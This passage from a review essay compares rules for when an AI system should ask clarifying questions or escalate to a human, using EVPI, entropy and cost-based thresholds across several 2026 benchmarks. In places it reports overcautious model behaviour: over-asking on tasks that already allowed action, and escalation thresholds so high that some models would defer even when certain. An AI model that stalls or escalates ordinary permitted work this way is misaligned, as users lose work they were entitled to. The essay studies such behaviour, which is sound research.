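These are large differences, and the method needed no table of losses. Human judges also preferred the final model's responses to those of most rivals. But matching a reference question is a weak standard, because Rao and Daumé's experts rarely agreed on the best question. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether users got better results. They also left out methods that rank questions by EVPI, on the grounds that those methods start from a given list of questions. Their results show that ranking by information gain is better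 than not ranking, but they do not show that it is better than ranking by decision value.

Entropy alone was not enough to decide whether to ask. CLAIM also has a model judge whether the request lacks essential information. The judgement and the entropy threshold gave different results on 52% of the training requests, and another model had to decide those cases.

CLAIM's entropy also differs from the usual semantic entropy because it uses answers from five models instead of repeated samples from one. In the IN3 set, 88% of requests need clarification. The threshold flagged 73% of them when five models answered once each, but only 34% when one model answered repeatedly. A model that always assumes the same meaning gives consistent answers to an ambiguous request, just as it does when it repeats a mistake. But with five models, the threshold flagged too many requests in the other two sets,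 for example 61% in CLAMBER, where half need clarification.

There is also a way to reward information about the answer directly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model to ask questions whose replies make the correct answer more probable. The reward for a question is

$$\log P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{with the reply})-\log P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{without it})$$

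This is a forecaster's gain under the logarithmic score, so the method belongs to the third view. A reply that has no bearing on the answer produces no gain, however much it reveals about the user. On questions about financial tables, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score, which measures how well the words of an answer match a reference, of 0.795, compared with 0.581 for an earlier version that lacked this training and never asked. The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Part of this came from a separate reward for asking only when a label marked the question as ambiguous. The training also requires the correct answers, which developers do not have for most requests.

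### When in a task a question still helps

An agent working through a long task must also decide when to ask. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and gave it back after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. They ran more than 6,000 trials with four models. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means what the agent should produce, and "input" means which data it should use.

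| Task and missing information | Given at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Using software tools, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Repairing code, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Repairing code, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

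In the tool tasks, learning the goal in the first tenth of the work helped a lot, but learning it after 70% barely helped. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, probably because an agent can find some of it by exploring. Gulati and colleagues conclude in their abstract that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. Their figures for code repair contradict this, since learning the goal after 90% of the steps still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. Each row of the table covers only 18 to 28 cases, so small differences mean little. A third set of tasks was too hard for the models, so it showed no clear effect of timing.

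They explain the decline by how much of the agent's work depends on the missing fact. If $V(t)$ is the value of an answer at time $t$ and $C(t)$ is the share of the work already committed to an assumption about it, then

$$V(t)\le V(0)\,\bigl(1-C(t)\bigr)$$

An agent that builds a report around calendar quarters may have to discard most of it if it later learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. The entropy over the two meanings may be 1 bit both before the first step and after the thirtieth, while the value of asking falls sharply. This favours asking by decision value in principle, but a developer can get much of the benefit with either measure by having the agent check the goal before it starts. REVOIR avoids the timing problem in its household test by asking all its questions before acting.

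Agents that chose for themselves when to ask often asked late. In 300 office-task sessions with three models that their makers have since replaced, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. That is late for a question about the goal, at least if the tool tasks are typical.

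### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users, who never get tired of questions and usually know exactly what they want. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared theirs with nine human annotators. The annotator and the simulated user agreed on whether the answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, but annotators accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Real users may therefore need fewer corrections than the tests suggest, which would lower the value of asking by either rule.

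The simulated user was also set to give a dismissive reply, such as "Just go with your best guess", to a fifth of the questions. REVOIR still had the highest correctness when its answer was final. When corrections were allowed and Llama-3.1-8B was the assistant, its correctness came within 0.004 of REIGN's, with roughly half as many questions.

Language models also marked the answers. Annotators preferred one answer in 57 pairs and saw no difference in 39 others. In 41 of the 57, the preferred answer also got the higher mark. That is reasonable agreement, but a small bias in the marking could account for a lead of 0.01. REVOIR also has an advantage because the ratings it uses to choose questions follow almost the same criteria as the final marking, which REIGN has no access to. An assistant in ordinary use would have to guess what its user cares about, so its ratings would be less accurate.

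REVOIR and the agent from Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead, so they can stop too early when two answers are useful only together, as with the meeting between Anna and Ben. Choosing questions by information gain can do better there. This weakness may not show up in current tests, because one well-chosen question can resolve many of their ambiguous requests.

A better experiment would vary ambiguity and stakes independently. Researchers could write groups of requests with the same possible meanings but different consequences, such as choosing a restaurant for a casual lunch or for a guest with a severe allergy. Every method would get the same guesses, probabilities and candidate questions from one model, so only the rule for asking would differ. The three rules would be decision value, information gain about the answer and an entropy threshold. Researchers would test each rule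 with several penalties for asking, so they could compare the rules at equal numbers of questions. Real participants would bring their own tasks, and researchers would measure money, time or errors that people could check, instead of using a model's rating.

The experiment would also need to test the value rule with both the losses participants stated and losses the model guessed. If the decision view is right, the value rule's lead over information gain should be small when all mistakes are equally bad and grow as the stakes become more uneven. If the lead appeared only with stated losses, a general assistant that has to guess them would do as well with information gain. The study would have to be large. For example, if the difference between two methods on a single request had a standard deviation of 0.25, measuring an average lead of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.005 would take about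 2,500 requests.

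## Can language models tell which missing facts matter?

Before a system can calculate the value of a question, it has to think of the question. It then needs the user's options, the losses for each, and a probability for each possible reply. An error in any of these makes the calculated value wrong. The experiments on choosing questions partly avoided the problem of coming up with them, because a prompt told the model to write a few sensible candidates. Several studies from 2026 test the harder parts, which are finding the facts that matter and turning beliefs into choices.

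### Decisive facts and their lookalikes

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles, assigning nurses and blending sweets. The agent gets a request and some records, which lack several facts about the day. An operator, played by a language model, has those facts but answers only questions about specific objects. For example, it answers "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but gives no information in reply to "Any other constraints?" The operator can send up to 15 messages, and the agent knows that only its first plan counts.

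Because every task is an optimization problem, a solver can calculate how much each missing fact matters. A plan has a loss of 1 if nobody could carry it out. The loss of a workable plan is its shortfall from the best one, as a share of the best plan's result, with a maximum of 1. For a fact $h$, the solver takes the problem with $h$ and the problem without it, and looks for the plan $x$ whose worse result is least bad:

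$$\Delta_h=\min_x \max\{\ell(x,\text{without } h),\ \ell(x,\text{with } h)\}$$

This number is called the minimax regret. It uses no probabilities, but it is closely related to the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). The best plan for each version of the problem has a loss of 0, so the EVPI is the lowest average loss that a single plan can achieve over the two versions. An average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, so the EVPI is at most $\Delta_h$. If the agent gives both versions some probability, both measures are zero exactly when one plan is best for both versions.

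The task about blending sweets shows why a large effect on the outcome isn't enough. The records contain old prices for two ingredients. With today's prices, the highest possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if the old price of glucose syrup still held, and $5,110 if the old price of maltose did. Both price changes cost the firm money, but only the maltose price changes the best blend. Its regret is 0.093, while the regret for the glucose syrup price is 0, because no plan could avoid that part of the loss. An agent that asked whatever would most improve its profit forecast would ask about both. (If the manager also had to promise a bank a profit figure that afternoon, the syrup price would matter after all.)

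Some facts matter only in combination, like the locations of Anna and Ben in the earlier meeting example. In a task about shared rides, a hidden rule limits each passenger's ride to 25 minutes. The rule has a regret of 0 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. An agent that valued facts one at a time, starting from the records, would therefore see no reason to ask about it. The pattern is reversed for Vehicle 1's deadline, which is 10:00 rather than the 11:40 given in the records. This fact has a regret of 0.353 by itself, but only 0.007 once the agent knows everything else.

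Many of the decisive facts have a lookalike, which has the same form but is about another object and doesn't change the best plan. For example, Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but the same plan is best with or without that deadline. An agent that asks indiscriminately should learn decisive facts and lookalikes at about the same rate.

| Model | Decisive facts learned | Lookalikes learned | First plans that could not be carried out | Average loss of first plan | Average loss if given every fact |
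|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could mostly solve the problems when given all the facts, so most of the loss came from what they failed to find out. Excluding GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked fewer than one question per task, the models learned 39–52% of the decisive facts and 32–41% of the lookalikes. On 17 of the larger tasks, the preference for decisive facts disappeared. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the lookalikes. Even the overall preference is uncertain, because each model attempted each task only once. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% intervals are 42–63% for decisive facts and 30–53% for lookalikes.

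I think the lookalikes are a slightly unfair control, because the solver judges the value of a fact it already knows, while an agent has to decide whether a question is worth asking before it hears the answer. The 10:40 deadline for vehicle 2 was harmless, but a 9:00 deadline might have ruined the plan, so an agent that thought both were possible would have had a good reason to ask. An ideal agent would therefore ask about some lookalikes too, and nobody has worked out how many. This doesn't excuse the models' plans, though, since more than half of even the best model's first plans were impossible to carry out.

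The three models that asked regularly started with very different average losses, but feedback of up to two rejections brought them all down to between 0.42 and 0.45. The agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, without having to ask. Real people also correct an agent less fully than simulated ones do. When 19 volunteers played the operator in 79 sessions, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulator to behave more like the volunteers before the main test.

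### When the prompt names the unknown

The benchmark in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* sets an easier task, because the prompt shows the model what is unresolved. For example, a group might be choosing an apartment but not have decided which of two they prefer. The other problems involve dividing objects, scheduling meetings and matching two sets of people.

Let $\Gamma(p)$ be the set of acceptable actions if the group's full preferences are $p$. The model should act if

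$$\bigcap_p \Gamma(p)\neq\varnothing$$

which means that at least one action is acceptable under every set of preferences the group might have. If each possibility has an acceptable action but none suits them all, the model should ask. If no action satisfies the constraints, a question about preferences can't help, and the model should propose the cheapest permitted change to the constraints. A similar rule covers cases where the group's objective is unclear.

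If "acceptable" means "best", the model acts under this rule exactly when the EVPI would be zero no matter what the probabilities were. In all other cases it has to ask a question, even if the troublesome possibility is very unlikely or the stakes are tiny, which makes the rule cruder than decision value. For example, the model would have to ask someone about a 5% chance that their favourite café is shut.

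GPT-6 Astra made the right choice on 92.57% of 4,320 tasks. It made 303 of its 321 errors on tasks where it already had grounds to act. It erred on 14% of those tasks, which made up half the total, and on 0.8% of the tasks that needed a question or a change to the constraints. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same weakness and made 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted. A system that errs in this direction is annoying but fairly safe as long as its users keep reading its questions.

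The result also depends heavily on how the prompt describes the answer. The researchers built a separate set of 540 task pairs in which the two tasks shared selected surface features but only one called for action. With the original wording, GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 76.67% of pairs. When the prompt spelled out the permitted decisions and what each reply had to contain, the figure rose to 98.33%. The new wording gave away no answers, and the scoring program could already read the model's replies to the original prompt.

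On 1,080 pairs from the main benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 85.74% to 89.17%. The score reached 95.19% when the prompt also asked for supporting evidence, such as an action that would suit each possible preference. To provide that evidence, a model has to do much of the comparison that the decision view recommends. So a model that scores low under one prompt may still be able to tell which unknowns matter, but not do so unless it is asked to show its working.

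This probably explains much of the difference from Ask2Decide. GPT-6 Astra had to judge one unknown named in the prompt, which had two possible values when it was a preference. The planning agents had to imagine which of many records might be out of date, then trace the effect through a timetable. The comparison is loose because the models and problems differ, but it suggests that current models are better at judging a named unknown than at finding one.

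### Confidence that does not reach the choice

A system can find the right unknown, attach a good probability to it and still choose badly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by telling models the penalty for a wrong answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points and declining to answer earned 0. With confidence $c$, answering has an expected score of $c-(1-c)\lambda$, so a model should answer only if

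$$c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 9% for a penalty of 0.1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models, mostly from 2025, answered almost everything at both penalties. Their stated confidence hardly changed, as it should, because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be true. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then made the decision for the models by applying the formula to their stated confidence. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, this improved the score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5 mini, for example, went from −0.537 to −0.087 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scored below zero, so a program that never answered would have done better. The formula was correct, but the models' stated confidence was far too high. For Gemini 3 Flash, stated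 confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

On the other side, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that confidence influences whether some language models answer a question. The team first measured models' confidence on multiple-choice questions and later offered them the same questions with an option to abstain. When GPT-4o's confidence was 10 points higher, its chance of abstaining was about 12 points lower. The team also altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence.

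The models may not be applying the confidence threshold they are given, even though they abstained more often as it rose. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident. Each question had four options, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time and GPT-4o should have answered all of them. Gemma hardly responded to the first wording of the instruction, and Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases before choosing one that worked.

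Moon studied 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points, so the 91% alone could be mistaken for a sign that the models had become careful. Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. Even then, they barely responded to the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where ignoring it scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1.

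Larger models do better than this. Moon reports that four frontier models in an earlier test abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a program that always abstained. A developer can get a probability from the model and have ordinary software compare it with the threshold. That removes one source of error, but the probability itself can still be wrong.

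### Splitting the loss between belief and action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of an agent's loss comes from poor choices and how much comes from missing information. This is the same distinction as in the earlier example of a user who follows the most common diagnosis. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid.

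The researchers trained probes to read the agent's beliefs about its situation from its activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The expected regret of a move equals the belief–action gap (how much worse the move is than the best move under those beliefs) plus the EVPI.

| Average over 3,194 moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
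| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| EVPI | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the beliefs | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Poor choices account for 69% of the regret before reasoning and 46% after it. Reasoning apparently helped the agent act on its beliefs without improving the beliefs themselves. In three failures the researchers describe, the agent correctly reported a wall in one direction and then walked into it.

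The rise in EVPI is harder to accept. The agent could see the whole grid at every step, so an ideal observer would have had nothing left to learn, and the true EVPI was always zero. The table instead reflects uncertainty in the beliefs decoded by the probes. On positions absent from their training data, the probes located the agent correctly 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, so they may have become worse at decoding the activations. The inferred values were also unreliable, predicting 45.2% of moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. The method is good, but this result shows how easily errors in the inputs can produce a convincing EVPI.

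*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients. The models could give a diagnosis or ask for one more item, but they could also pass the case to a clinician. At least two of the models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence, though it hadn't been told that the evidence was complete.

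Qwen's questions also did little to improve its accuracy. For 105 of its requests, Yang and Wu compared the item Qwen had chosen with one picked at random from the same patient's record.

| Outcome after the extra item | Chosen by Qwen | Picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct, among the diagnoses given | 64.8% | 66.7% |

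There are too few cases to be confident in any of these differences. In the 81 cases where the two items differed, Qwen's choice led to the better result 16 times, the random item did so 16 times, and the rest were ties. A correct diagnosis counts here as better than passing the case on, and a wrong one as worse. If the pattern is real, Qwen picked information that made it more willing to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable. In that case, a program that valued questions by how confident the model was after getting the answers would overrate them.

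The data can't show which model behaved best, because the records contain the right diagnosis for each patient but no losses and no agreed answer on when a doctor should ask or hand over. GPT-5.6 Terra also ran with its reasoning switched off, so the differences between models may partly reflect their settings.

### A false belief stays false inside the EVPI

If all the sampled answers give the same condition $s_0$, a program that treats shares as probabilities sets $p(s_0)=1$. Both terms of the EVPI then reduce to the same number:

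$$\mathrm{EVPI}=\min_a \ell(a,s_0)-\min_a \ell(a,s_0)=0$$

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, EVPI is zero for every table of losses, however severe the consequences. Semantic entropy is also zero, so replacing it with EVPI doesn't help catch repeated errors.

Further evidence can't help such a program either. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1 to a muscle strain and 0 to a heart attack, and the user then tests positive on the heart attack test that is right 90% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of 0 by the strength of the evidence, so the probability of a heart attack stays at 0 and the program still recommends rest. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is therefore zero for every test.

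A partly wrong belief does less obvious damage. Suppose the program puts the risk of a heart attack at 1% when it is really 5%. With the usual losses, it recommends staying home and computes an EVPI of 0.97. For someone who would otherwise stay home, the true gain from a perfect diagnosis is 0.05 × 97 = 4.85. If a perfect scan had a loss of 2, the program would recommend against it, although even a user with accurate beliefs should take it.

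Repeated errors are common enough to matter. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one that a model repeats across its random samples, and reports that these errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger, while inconsistent errors become rarer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that semantic entropy in the 2025 study had an AUC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for repeated ones. Semantic entropy did little better on common misconceptions, where Cho and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.58.

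Althoubi also found that reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. Two Qwen models answered the same questions with reasoning switched on and off. The chance that two wrong answers to a question matched was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. For the larger model on a set of ten-option questions, it rose from 59% to 77%. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions that a model got wrong more often than right, by a factor of 2.7 on average. A user of a reasoning model is therefore less likely to receive a wrong answer, but disagreement among its sampled answers is a weaker warning of the errors that remain.

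The program can avoid certainty by using Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary answer for each possible condition. With two possible conditions and 50 sampled answers, all "strain", the probability of a heart attack becomes 1/52, or 1.9%, and the user stays home. If the program samples only ten answers and all are "strain", the probability becomes 1/12, or 8.3%, and the user goes to hospital. The advice therefore depends on the number of samples, which has nothing to do with the user's health.

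Asking a second model is more promising, since the second model may not make the same mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that self-consistent errors often differ between models and that evidence from a second model's activations greatly improved detection. But *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit in which confident errors recurred in models from different providers. A second opinion is therefore an imperfect test, and its value depends on how often both models are wrong together, which a developer can learn only from cases where the truth is known.

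### Turning answer frequencies into probabilities

Suppose a developer follows up 1,000 users with chest pain for whom all ten sampled answers were "strain", and finds that 20 of them had a heart attack. The program can now treat ten "strain" answers as a 2% risk instead of 0%. The EVPI rises from 0 to 0.02 × 97 = 1.94, so a cheap test becomes worth having. The entropy also rises, but only to 0.14 bits. If the follow-up had found 40 heart attacks, the program would send all such users to hospital. Recorded outcomes can correct both measures, but only the EVPI reflects how bad a heart attack is.

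Present models need some repair of this kind. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model gave a probability above 99% to its answers on 68.9% of the English questions, and 65.6% of those answers were right. On the Arabic questions, 52.0% of the answers with such high confidence were right. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. It makes the probabilities less extreme by applying a single temperature, chosen on questions with known answers. It never changes which answer is most likely, so the model makes the same mistakes with more suitable confidence. The researchers warn that a low calibration error after scaling doesn't make the probabilities very useful.

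Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are usually well calibrated, and their proposed explanation also suggests why the mismatch arises. If a model were right 60% of the time when 70% of its answers agreed, it could improve its predictions of text by moving some probability away from its most common answer. Ordinary training should remove such easily corrected errors, provided that the model can predict before it starts writing how likely it is to give that answer. With step-by-step reasoning it often can't, because the answer depends on working it has not yet done. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, no longer pushes the model to match the frequencies in text.

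Methods that don't use known answers can't fix errors that a model repeats. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to state a confidence equal to the share of its sampled answers that agree. The proof behind the method assumes that the spread of answers reflects the model's real uncertainty about which one is correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the method trains it to state 100% confidence in that answer.

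Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the most complete account of the conversion. The developer first lists the states that matter, then decides which phrases express each one. In Dixon's example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, so the urgent state gets a total of 0.60. This is the clustering step of semantic entropy, except that the developer fixes the clusters in advance. A formula fitted to other cases then converts these totals into probabilities of the states, such as 0.51 for urgent and 0.48 for routine.

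Dixon fitted the formula on 240 simulated cases with known correct probabilities and tested it on 100 new ones. For two small OpenAI models, the converted probabilities were close to the correct ones, and ranges designed to contain the truth 90% of the time did so in 94% and 90% of the new cases. Before the conversion, the entropy of the models' wording had almost no correlation with the real uncertainty. Paraphrasing the evidence made little difference to the results, but changing its order mattered.

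Like the decision view, the method needs a list of states and a record of what turned out to be true. A hospital has both for chest pain, but a general assistant rarely has either. A formula fitted to one kind of question also may not suit another. Moon fitted one to trivia questions and applied it to a different set of factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the formula did worse than adding only the line that invited the model to abstain.

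### Supplying the inputs one at a time

An experiment could find where an agent goes wrong by giving it the correct inputs in stages. It would use planning tasks like those in Ask2Decide, but draw the hidden facts from a known distribution, so that each question's true EVSI could be calculated before anyone answered it. The agent would first work alone, then get a list of the facts that might be missing, then their probabilities, and finally a solver to find the best plan for each possible reply. Each stage would use at least two descriptions of the answer format, given how much the format affected GPT-6 Astra.

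If the list alone helped the agents a lot, that would mean models can judge how much a fact matters but fail to think of it, and a checklist from someone who knows the job might be enough. If the agents improved only with the probabilities, developers should work on calibration. If they needed the solver, a model's own estimate of decision value would be too poor to rely on, and choosing questions by entropy might do just as well where nobody can build a solver.

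Errors that a model repeats across its samples need a separate study, using real cases with known outcomes in which all the samples agreed. Researchers would fit the conversion from frequencies to probabilities at one hospital and apply it at another. They would then compare how much harm patients avoided when a fixed number of tests went to those with the highest EVPI and when the same number went to those with the highest entropy. Both measures would have to use the same converted probabilities. If only one did, it would appear better mostly because of calibration.

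## When should a person review what the system does?

A developer who uses semantic entropy to decide when a person should step in has to choose a cut-off, say 0.5 bits. The usual method is to try several values on questions with known answers and keep one that catches enough errors without sending too many cases to a person. What counts as "enough" and "too many" depends on how bad a missed error is compared with an extra review, but nobody writes that comparison down. The same cut-off then applies whether a mistake would waste a minute or delete a customer's records. On the decision view, the developer should state the comparison and work out the cut-off from it.

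### A threshold derived from costs

Suppose a review costs $c_r$, a mistake costs $c_e$, and the reviewer is always right. If the system's answer is right with probability $p$, acting alone has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_e$, while escalating costs $c_r$. The system should therefore act alone only if

$$p>1-\frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

If a review costs 1, the confidence threshold for acting alone is 0.98 when an error costs 50 and 0.75 when an error costs 4. A system that is 90% sure should ask for a review in the first case and act alone in the second.

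Entropy is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. With more than two possible answers, it doesn't determine $p$ either. A system that assigns 90% probability to one answer and spreads the other 10% evenly over ten alternatives has an entropy of 0.80 bits. So does a system that assigns 76% to one answer and 24% to a single alternative.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold has the lowest expected cost if the system's probabilities are calibrated. It also shows that a constant bias in the probabilities shifts the threshold by the same amount. Suppose an error costs 50, a review costs 1, and the system overstates its chance of being right by 5 percentage points. It then starts acting alone at a true probability of 0.93, where its errors cost 3.5 per case on average, more than the review would.

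The rule applies the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). A perfect reviewer supplies perfect information, so the value of a review is the EVPI, which equals the expected regret of acting on the system's best answer, $(1-p)c_e$. The system should therefore escalate whenever the EVPI exceeds the cost of a review. Stated this way, the rule also covers mistakes with unequal costs. In case 2 (95% muscle strain, 5% heart attack), the EVPI is 2.85, so calling a doctor who could settle the diagnosis is worthwhile at a cost of 1. In case 1 (four minor illnesses), the EVPI is 0, so the call isn't worthwhile at any positive cost.

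### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers are right with some probability $a$ below 1. If the reviewer's decision replaces the system's, escalating costs $c_r+(1-a)c_e$ on average, and the threshold falls to

$$p>a-\frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time and an error cost of 50, the system should act alone above 0.93.

For a system that is 97% sure, this reviewer would do harm even if the review were free, because the error rate would rise from 3% to 5%. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which says that free evidence can't hurt an ideal agent, because an ideal agent would treat the reviewer's opinion as evidence and not as an order. Suppose the question has two possible answers, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the system's and equally likely for either answer. If the reviewer disagrees with a system that was 97% sure, the system's answer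 is still 63% likely to be right, so the agent should keep it. The opinion would never change the action, so its expected value of sample information (EVSI) is 0. Under these assumptions, the EVSI is $c_e(a-p)$ if the reviewer is more accurate than the system and 0 otherwise. For a system that is 90% sure, it is 2.5.

The reviewer's independence from the system matters a lot. A reviewer who tends to accept whatever the system proposes will repeat many of its mistakes, so the review is worth less than this formula implies.

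### Where models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that eight language models use when nobody tells them the costs. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers fitted a line to each model's choices and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

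The last column of the table applies the cost rule in reverse to show which error cost would justify each threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

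A result over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its answers were certain to be right. Neither model size nor model family predicted the thresholds. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would in effect be treating a mistake as one fifth as serious as before, probably without noticing.

Some models made better choices when the prompt included how bad a wrong answer was compared with escalating. With a wrong answer described in the prompt as four times as bad, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 75.8% of the time, up from 64.7%, and more reasoning raised this to 87.1%. Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved unless it could also reason at length, which raised its rate from 62.0% to 78.8%.

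Training worked best. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which the training had left out. But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure, and the model had learned to apply the rule without learning to estimate its own chance of being right. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. At the cost ratio of 4, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

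### Savings from cost-based review

Content moderators have more data on what reviews and mistakes cost than most users of language models do. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small model to predict when a moderating language model is wrong. Its inputs were the entropy and other features of the probabilities over labels, the model's stated confidence, and flags for missing evidence or an unclear policy. On a set of text posts labelled by GPT-4o-mini, they report a cost of $127 when trusting the model on every post, $138 with an entropy threshold, and $38 with the trained predictor.

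The $38 is too low because the published formula credits each caught error twice. It leaves the error's cost out of the total, then subtracts that cost as well. The number of errors each method caught can be worked out from the published accuracy scores. Crediting each caught error once gives about $120 for the trained predictor and more than $210 for the entropy threshold. The predictor is still much better than the entropy threshold, but most of its saving over no review disappears.

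Review saves so little here because its cost is high relative to the cost of an error. Bachar and colleagues put the ratio at about 0.64, so the system should act alone whenever it is more than 36% likely to be right. Review is worthwhile only for posts that the model has probably mislabelled, but the entropy threshold sent 339 of roughly 900 posts to review, and about two thirds of those already had the right label. Results on short videos were mixed, and for one Gemini model even the trained predictor cost slightly more than no review, by the paper's formula.

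*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a case with the opposite cost structure, a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. It assigns illustrative costs of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. If the reviewer is always right, the system should escalate a "safe" prediction when the chance of error is above 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only when it is above 33%, so no single threshold is right for both.

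| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, warning above a 50% risk | 0% | about 2.6 |
| Classifier alone, warning threshold adjusted for costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Review based on a trained error predictor | 44% | 0.567 |
| Review based on the classifier's own confidence | 31% | 0.416 |

Most of the saving doesn't require a reviewer. Lowering the risk level at which the classifier warns removes about three quarters of the cost by improving the decision rule, without better information.

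The trained predictor also ranked errors better than the classifier's confidence did (an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869), yet it led to higher costs. To apply the 1% threshold, it had to detect very small risks after training on only 1,195 days. Small mistakes in that range barely affect an AUC, but they send many safe days to the expert. The trained predictor led to lower costs than raw confidence on six of 12 other classifiers.

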